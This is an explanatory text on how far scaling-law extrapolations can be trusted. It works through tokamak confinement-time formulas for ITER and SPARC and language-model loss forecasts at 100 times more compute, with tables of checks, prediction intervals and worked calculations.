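Forecast errors come from future shocks and from uncertainty about the drift. The uncertainty about the drift becomes the larger source when the forecast covers more years than the data. With ten years of data and shocks of 0.15, the typical error is 17% after one year, 51% after five and almost a factor of two after ten. Farmer and Lafond found that successive shocks tended to be correlated, which makes the errors larger. Once the theory accounted for this correlation, it agreed well with the spread of the hindcast errors.

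Fusion's stall caused a much larger forecast error than the random-walk formula predicts. Extending the 1969–1995 trend to 2023 overestimates the record triple product by a factor of about 90,000, an error of 11.4 in natural logarithms. Even with annual shocks of 0.5, the formula gives a typical error of only 3.8 for a forecast of that length. The random walk allows for good and bad years, but it assumes that the average rate of progress never changes. Farmer and Lafond also left out technologies without a significant rate of improvement, so their results are of little use for estimating how often progress fails altogether.

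Replacing dates with a cause does not always improve the forecast. Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, studied 51 products and technologies using cumulative production $Z$ as the input. In an experience curve, cost falls as $Z^{-w}$. If production grows as $e^{gt}$, then

$$\text{cost} \propto Z^{-w} \propto e^{-wgt},$$

so a fit to production and a fit to dates give nearly the same predictions. The two separate when production changes pace. Suppose that cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production. If production doubles every two years and then only every six, the decline against dates becomes three times slower while the experience curve stays exactly as it was.

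Trends can also break through sudden jumps. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 37 historical trends (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). It found ten events that clearly produced more progress in a single step than the previous rate would have produced in a century. They included the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and the discovery of a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. Growth rates also changed sharply in many of the trends, often at about the same time as a jump.

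The group looked for jumps where it expected to find them, so its count of ten events in 37 trends can't be read as the chance that an ordinary trend will break. Many of the records cover centuries, so the chance in any one year is much smaller. The count would also exclude both main cases above, because neither made a century's progress in one step. Fusion's triple product stalled, and METR's horizon began to double faster.

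AI forecasting has no comparable record of past errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. METR published its first horizon trend only in March 2025, so even a two-year forecast made then cannot be checked until March 2027.

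## What to check before extrapolating

Records of past errors give only an average chance that a trend will break. A forecaster studying a particular machine or model can learn more by comparing it with the systems used to fit the formula. The table lists nine checks, starting with those that need only existing data and ending with one that may need a new experiment.

| Check | Compute or ask | Warning sign | Response |
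|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distance | How far is the target from the data, for each input and for all inputs together? | It lies outside the range of an input, or few past systems had a similar combination | Widen the interval and look for data nearer the target |
| 2. Outside conditions | What differs about the target that the formula leaves out? | A condition that few or no past systems shared | Fit a separate constant if there are data, or make a separate forecast for each possible effect |
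| 3. Collinearity | Did the inputs rise together, and does the target follow the same pattern? | Variance inflation factors above 5 and a target that breaks the pattern | Find or run experiments that vary the inputs separately |
| 4. Held-out test | How well does the formula predict a whole machine or model family left out of the fit, after a jump as large as the planned one? | Errors much larger than the scatter of the fit, or mostly in one direction | Base the interval on these errors |
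| 5. Rival formulas | What do other formulas with a similar fit predict? | They disagree by more than their intervals | Give the whole range and find the assumption that separates them |
| 6. Theory | Do the exponents satisfy known physical constraints? | A clear violation, or a simulation with a different exponent | Refit with the constraint if its assumptions hold for the target |
| 7. Optimisation | Did anyone choose the design, or the data, by the measured quantity? | The target is the best of many candidates, or the data include only the best results | Lower the prediction, or use a measure that nobody optimised |
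| 8. Outcome | How large an error in the outcome does an error in the prediction cause? | The interval for the outcome includes failure | Add a margin or choose a less sensitive design |
| 9. Early result | What is the cheapest measurement on which the rivals disagree? | It comes only after the main commitment | Divide the commitment into stages |

### Comparing the target with past systems

The Mahalanobis distance, which Wang and colleagues used to find unusual plasmas, measures how far a target lies from the data in combination. If $z$ lists the logarithms of the target's inputs, $\mu$ their averages in the data and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, the distance $d$ is given by

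$$d^2 = (z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

For two inputs, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation $r$, this becomes

$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2r z_1z_2 + z_2^2}{1-r^2}.$$

Current and loss power have a correlation of 0.83 in the tokamak database. A machine two standard deviations above average in both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the database average, which takes this correlation into account. A machine one standard deviation above average in current and one below in power has a distance of 3.4, so it is more unusual even though each of its inputs is closer to average. Squared distances grow with the number of inputs and average nine in a database with nine inputs, so the forecaster should compare the target's distance with those of the measurements in the database.

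The distance does not account for conditions that the formula leaves out. In *Uncertainties in the confinement time prediction for ITER*, Kardaun divides these hidden variables into those that engineers can control and those that matter physically but nobody can yet control. Wall material is controllable. Experiments can reveal its effect, and the analyst can then add it to the formula or restrict the data to one type of wall. Any estimate of the uncertainty from an unknown hidden variable is largely speculative.

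Collinearity matters most when the target departs from the past relationship between the inputs. A simple test is to regress one input on the others in the past data and see how far the target lies from that fit.

### Testing the formula against data, rivals and theory

A held-out test is too easy if the fit includes models closely related to the one being predicted. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem when it predicts benchmark scores. For example, to predict scores for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained to follow instructions, the analysis left out the base model of that size and every model derived from it. Nearly all the 95% prediction intervals contained the observed scores. The intervals were wide for GPQA and MuSR, two benchmarks on which scores did not rise cleanly with model size.

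Agreement between rival formulas is reassuring only if they rest on different data or assumptions. Yushmanov and colleagues fitted L-mode data with a second kind of formula, in which part of the confinement time is proportional to $1/P$ and the rest does not depend on power. It gave 2.0 seconds for the 1990 ITER design, and their power law gave 1.95 seconds. At twice the heating power, however, the second formula would give 1.75 seconds and the power law 1.38 seconds, so their close agreement at the planned power is partly a coincidence. Both formulas also describe L-mode, so their agreement was not evidence about H-mode.

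Murari, Lungaroni and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive learning for disruption prediction in non-stationary conditions*, show how far rivals can diverge. They used a search program that tries many kinds of equation and keeps those with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. They first gave it only tokamak data with currents below 0.5 megaamperes, then added data at higher currents in two steps:

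| Currents in the data (megaamperes) | Measurements | Range of predictions for ITER (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 702 | 0.12 to 95 |
| Also 1.5 to 2.5 | 1,428 | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| Also 3.5 to 5 | 1,480 | 2.6 to 4.3 |

The last step brought the data closer to ITER's 15 megaamperes but slightly widened the range of predictions. A narrow range may therefore widen again when new data are added.

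A theoretical constraint such as Kadomtsev's can narrow the choice of exponents, but the analyst should first test whether the data are consistent with it. Riedel found, with a little over 75% confidence, that early H-mode data departed from Kadomtsev's constraint, probably because of radiation losses. Imposing the constraint anyway reduced the stated uncertainty for ITER from 34.9% to 32.4%. If radiation does matter in ITER, the lower figure understates the uncertainty.

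Simulations can also test a single exponent. In IPB98(y,2), confinement time grows as ion mass to the power 0.19. *Prediction of Performance and Turbulence in ITER Burning Plasmas* gives a simulated confinement time of 2.15 seconds for a hydrogen plasma in ITER. Scaling that value by the exponent gives between 2.4 and 2.6 seconds for deuterium and for the deuterium–tritium fuel, but the simulation gives about 2.2 seconds for both. This disagreement has little effect on the ITER forecast, because going from deuterium to the fuel mixture raises the formula's prediction by only 4%.

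### Selected data, outcomes and early results

Optimisation can enter through the choice of data as well as the design. Butt and colleagues fitted fusion power to plasma current using the best pulses from each tokamak. They concluded that one gigawatt of fusion power would need at least 20 megaamperes, and called this estimate optimistic because the data excluded less successful pulses.

The fit also shows why forecasts should be kept separate from measurements. With achieved results alone, fusion power grew as current to the power 1.98, with an R-squared of 0.77. When Butt and colleagues added the planned values for SPARC and ITER, the exponent rose to 2.30 and R-squared to 0.97. ITER's planned value assumes that IPB98(y,2) is correct, so its agreement with the trend is not independent evidence. The estimated current needed for a gigawatt of fusion power is 21 megaamperes with the planned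 machines included and 30 without them.

To estimate how a prediction error affects the outcome, the forecaster multiplies the error by how much the outcome changes per unit change in the prediction. If the error is large, the forecaster instead recalculates the outcome at both ends of the interval. In Butt and colleagues' comparison for SPARC, the formula fitted only to metal-walled machines predicts a confinement time a third shorter than IPB98(y,2) does, which roughly halves the projected triple product.

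Murari and colleagues also propose running the next experiment under the conditions closest to the existing data where the rival formulas' predictions differ by more than their intervals. A measurement there rules out some of the formulas at the lowest risk, and the analyst can then refit and repeat. With data only below 0.5 megaamperes, the predictions already differed by that much between 1.5 and 2.5 megaamperes, so rejecting the prediction of 95 seconds would not have required a machine of ITER's size. Before the experiment, the forecaster should write down what each formula predicts and how large a miss would change the plan.

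### What a prediction interval should include

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future result with a stated probability. It is usually wider than a confidence interval for the fitted curve, because a new result also differs from the curve. For the 1990 ITER design, ordinary regression gave a half-width of 14% at two standard deviations. Yushmanov and colleagues approximated much of this with

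$$\text{half-width} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{N}\left(\frac{d_S^2}{0.15}+\frac{d_q^2}{2.0}\right)}.$$

$N$ is the number of measurements, about 1,200. ITER's distance from the database average was $d_S = 0.47$ in the logarithm of its shape index and $d_q = 0.525$ in the logarithm of a similar index for the safety factor. The constants 0.15 and 2.0 measure how well the data determine the effect of each index. The result is about 9%, and the other inputs account for the rest of the 14%.

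ITER was about equally far from the data in both directions, but shape contributes over 90% of the variance in this formula because past machines hardly varied in shape. The formula also divides by $N$, which treats 1,200 measurements from 13 tokamaks as independent. Yushmanov and colleagues called the 14% a lower bound because it ignored differences between tokamaks and assumed that a power law in the chosen inputs was correct.

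Riedel's random-coefficient model treats those differences as random. For measurement $i$ on tokamak $j$,

$$\ln\tau_{ij} = x_{ij}^T(\beta + b_j) + e_{ij},$$

where $x_{ij}$ contains the logarithms of the inputs, $\beta$ the average exponents, $b_j$ the tokamak's own departures from them, and $e_{ij}$ the remaining scatter. Riedel estimated the model in two stages:

1. Fit each tokamak separately to find its exponents for current, field, density and power, then average these over the tokamaks. The weight of each tokamak's exponent is proportional to $1/(v_j+\omega^2)$, where $v_j$ is the variance of its own estimate and $\omega^2$ the variance between tokamaks.
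2. Correct each tokamak's average confinement time for those four inputs, and fit the corrected averages to size, elongation and the ratio of the two radii, which hardly vary within one machine.

When a tokamak has many measurements, $v_j$ is small and the tokamak's weight depends almost entirely on $\omega^2$. A thousand extra measurements from JET then add little compared with data from a new machine. According to Riedel's paper on L-mode, differences between tokamaks accounted for over 90% of the variance in the exponents.

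For H-mode, Riedel obtained 4.65 seconds with an uncertainty of 32%. The 32% is probably one standard deviation, since Riedel's 21% for L-mode is close to the 20% that Yushmanov and colleagues gave for one standard deviation. If so, the two-standard-deviation interval would run from about 2.5 to 8.8 seconds. It is wide mainly because only one of the six tokamaks was large.

The choice of data can change a prediction by more than its interval suggests. For ITER in L-mode, Riedel predicted 1.82 seconds ± 14% using data from one kind of plasma and 2.27 seconds ± 21% using all the data. The second prediction falls outside the first range. Neither range allows for a single large change, such as a new wall material.

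A simple example shows how the two sources of error combine. Suppose that the fit has a standard error of 7%, half of the 14% above, and that a new machine typically departs from the average relationship by 15%. If the errors are independent, their variances add:

$$\sqrt{0.07^2+0.15^2}\approx 0.17.$$

For a prediction of 3.6 seconds with a combined error of 17% (one standard deviation), the two-standard-deviation range is about 2.6 to 5.0 seconds. The fit error alone would give 3.1 to 4.1 seconds. Halving the fit error by collecting more data from existing machines would reduce the combined error only from 17% to 15%.

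Kardaun lists five meanings that fusion researchers have given to a 95% interval for ITER. In ordinary regression, the interval covers the true average confinement time with 95% probability if the formula is correct. Riedel imagined building 1,000 ITERs and running one pulse in each, with 950 of the results falling inside the interval. Tomonori Takizuka said the result must fall inside, "otherwise I lose my job". Kardaun suggested substituting the alternative measurements of stored energy available for each tokamak, and Dorland and Kotschenreuther suggested taking the range of plausible curved fits.

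Each definition except Takizuka's covers only some of the possible errors. Kardaun therefore combined the statistical evidence with specialists' judgement and put the standard deviation at 20 to 25%. For the larger ITER design of the time, which had a predicted confinement time of about 6 seconds, this gave an interval of 3.5 to 9 seconds.

Developers of language models can estimate intervals from past forecast errors, because they can train many models. A common method, the bootstrap, refits the formula to random samples of the data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this measures the uncertainty of the curve but leaves out the scatter of a new result around it. It recommends conformal prediction, which works as follows for a forecast at larger scale:

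1. Fit the formula to the smaller training runs and predict the larger ones.
2. Record each error, $\ln(\text{predicted loss}) - \ln(\text{actual loss})$.
3. Repeat with many different cut-offs between small and large runs.
4. Find the range that contains the middle 90% of the errors, and apply it to the new forecast.

If earlier forecasts ranged from 0.5% too low to 2% too high, the new interval extends from about 2% below the forecast to 0.5% above it. This method assumes that the next error will resemble the earlier ones, so errors from tenfold extrapolations cannot justify the same interval for a hundredfold extrapolation.

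### Applying the checks to ITER

ITER's major radius is about twice that of the largest machines in the database, and its shape index is still between 1.5 and 1.6. Its tungsten wall is another change, for which Butt and colleagues found a penalty of 10% with three inputs and about 15% with more than five. Collinearity is less of a concern than for SPARC, because ITER's current and size increase together, as they did in past machines.

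Held-out tests suggest a wider interval than the ±28% (a standard deviation of 14%) quoted in the first section. When Hammett and colleagues left out one tokamak at a time, the typical error was 0.22 in logarithms, so the 17% in the example above is not especially cautious.

Before comparing predictions of confinement time, the forecaster should check that they define it in the same way. For ITER, a simulation gives 2.2 seconds and IPB98(y,2) gives 3.6 seconds, but the two imply similar stored energy. Multiplying 2.2 seconds by ITER's total heating of 150 megawatts gives 330 megajoules, and multiplying 3.6 seconds by the formula's loss power of 87 megawatts gives about 315. The difference between the two times probably comes mostly from which losses each definition includes.

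The difference between Hall and colleagues' two formulas is real. They predict 3.8 and 1.9 seconds, and Hall and colleagues' classifier gave ITER an 84% probability of belonging with the plasmas behind the longer time. The weighted average is

$$0.84\times3.8 + 0.16\times1.9 \approx 3.5\ \text{seconds}.$$

This average is close to the IPB98(y,2) prediction, but it doesn't show the risk of a much lower value. The gap between the two formulas alone gives a standard deviation of 0.7 seconds, and an error of 17% in each formula raises it to 0.9. With external heating fixed at 50 megawatts, as in the earlier calculation of ITER's gain, 3.8 seconds corresponds to a gain of about 12 and 1.9 seconds to a gain below 2. The average of 3.5 seconds corresponds to a gain of about 9, which neither formula predicts.

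The 84% is also uncertain, since the classifier's balanced accuracy was only about 75%. The artificial examples in its training data also push its probabilities towards the rarer group. If the classifier saw equal numbers of both groups, but the rarer one really made up 20% of plasmas, the corrected odds would be

$$\frac{0.84}{0.16}\times\frac{0.80}{0.20} = 21,$$

or a probability of 95%. Extrapolation could shift the figure in either direction. And even if ITER does belong to the larger group, that group's formula may still mispredict it, because all its data come from smaller machines.

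The next table shows how much the weight matters. The last column gives the chance that confinement time falls at least 15% short of 3.6 seconds, assuming a 17% error in each formula. A 15% shortfall would reduce ITER's gain to about 6 at fixed external heating.

| Weight on the 3.8-second formula | Average prediction (seconds) | Chance of a shortfall of 15% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.7 | 14% |
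| 84% | 3.5 | 24% |
| 70% | 3.2 | 37% |

Changing the weight from 95% to 70% lowers the average by 13% but makes a serious shortfall more than twice as likely. A designer who needs a gain of 10 should therefore pay more attention to the last column.

SPARC could provide an early result, since the same two formulas predict 0.88 and 0.46 seconds for it. If each formula has an error of 17%, a measurement of 0.77 seconds would raise the probability of the longer-time formula from 84% to over 99%, while a measurement of 0.52 seconds would lower it to about 4%. But the fit to metal-walled machines predicts 0.52 seconds, so a low result might be due to the wall. To separate the two explanations, physicists would need to compare plasmas with different pressures and collision rates inside SPARC. Even a good result would not test the formulas at ITER's larger size.

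### Applying the checks to 100 times more compute

Suppose a developer has trained models with $10^{19}$ to $10^{21}$ operations and wants to predict the loss at $10^{23}$. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), an error in the exponent matters more the further the prediction is from the data on a log scale. Here the target is 100 times the largest run, so an error of 0.01 changes the part of the loss above the floor by $0.01\times\ln 100$, or about 5%. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, that change is only 0.5% of the total loss.

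Uncertainty about the floor is often a bigger problem. The three curves below have identical values at $10^{19}$ and $10^{21}$ operations. The middle one follows the corrected formula, and the others assume a lower or higher floor.

| Floor | $10^{19}$ | $10^{20}$ | $10^{21}$ | $10^{22}$ | $10^{23}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 2.924 | 2.560 | 2.305 | 2.125 | 1.999 |
| 1.82 | 2.924 | 2.552 | 2.305 | 2.141 | 2.032 |
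| 1.90 | 2.924 | 2.544 | 2.305 | 2.155 | 2.060 |

The curves differ by at most 0.7% within the data, but at the target the highest loss is 3% above the lowest. That gap matters because near the floor, even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of compute. If the developer expects a loss of 2.032 and gets 2.060, the result is no better than what the middle curve predicts for half of the $10^{23}$ operations.

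The forecast also assumes that the larger model uses the same kind of text and an equally well tuned training recipe. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the larger model needs about 580 billion tokens, ten times as many as the largest existing run used. If the developer has to repeat text or add a new source, the old curve may no longer apply. If the developer chose the recipe because it had the best of many noisy small-scale results, some of its advantage will probably disappear.

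A proper held-out test of a hundredfold jump would need a wider range of compute, because the existing runs span a factor of 100 and the test would leave only the smallest scale for the fit. The developer could instead test tenfold jumps and allow for larger errors at the target. In the table, the gaps between the curves roughly double from $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$.

Forecasts of loss over this distance have worked well. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes a formula fitted to small models and used to predict the loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens with $10^{23}$ operations. The developers registered the forecast in advance and used 300 times less compute than the final run. The error was within 0.2%, equivalent to about 10% of the compute on the middle curve above. The particle-physics forecasts in *Predict before you train* also held over jumps of up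 to about a hundredfold. The training recipe stayed consistent in both cases.

The evidence for task scores covers shorter extrapolations. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated their formula to at most 6.7 times more compute. In that test, their formula and a broken power law both had average errors below three percentage points, but the broken power law's accuracy depended more on which runs they held out. For a hundredfold increase in compute, a developer should forecast loss and task scores separately and give the scores a much wider interval, especially if later training will target the same benchmarks.

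A training run with $10^{22}$ operations would make a good early test, using a tenth of the operations of the full run. At that size, the three curves differ by about 0.7% from one to the next, so a developer should first repeat small runs to measure how much the loss varies by chance. During the full run, the developer can update the forecast from the early scores. Hu and colleagues recommend using their network's intervals for this, because the intervals indicate when more training is needed to settle the question.

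### The case against too much caution

Any machine or model much larger than its predecessors will fail at least one of these checks, because it lies outside their data. A forecaster who rejects every extrapolation still needs an estimate, and the usual alternatives are less accurate. In the language-model example, assuming no improvement gives a loss of 2.305 at $10^{23}$ operations, which is at least 12% too high whichever of the three curves is correct. Choosing the wrong curve gives an error of at most 3%. In the *FusionFlux* test on larger tokamaks, guessing the average was typically wrong by a factor of four, while a power law was typically wrong by 32%.

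An interval can also be too wide to be useful. One from 0.12 to 95 seconds would probably contain the true confinement time, but no engineer could choose a machine's size from it. Kardaun notes that uncertainty raises construction costs and could make it harder to build smaller, commercially viable successors to ITER. To guard against a shortfall of two standard deviations, at 17% each, a designer needs a predicted confinement time 39% longer than the machine requires. If the designer changes only the size, IPB98(y,2) requires a radius 18% larger and a plasma volume 1.7 times as large. ITPA20-IL has a smaller size exponent, so it requires a volume 2.3 times as large.

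How cautious a forecaster should be depends on how much it costs to correct a mistake. A language-model developer can train an intermediate model for a tenth of the budget and stop if the loss is too high. A tokamak designer rarely has an intermediate machine to test, so it makes sense to pay for spare heating power or the capacity to run at a higher current.
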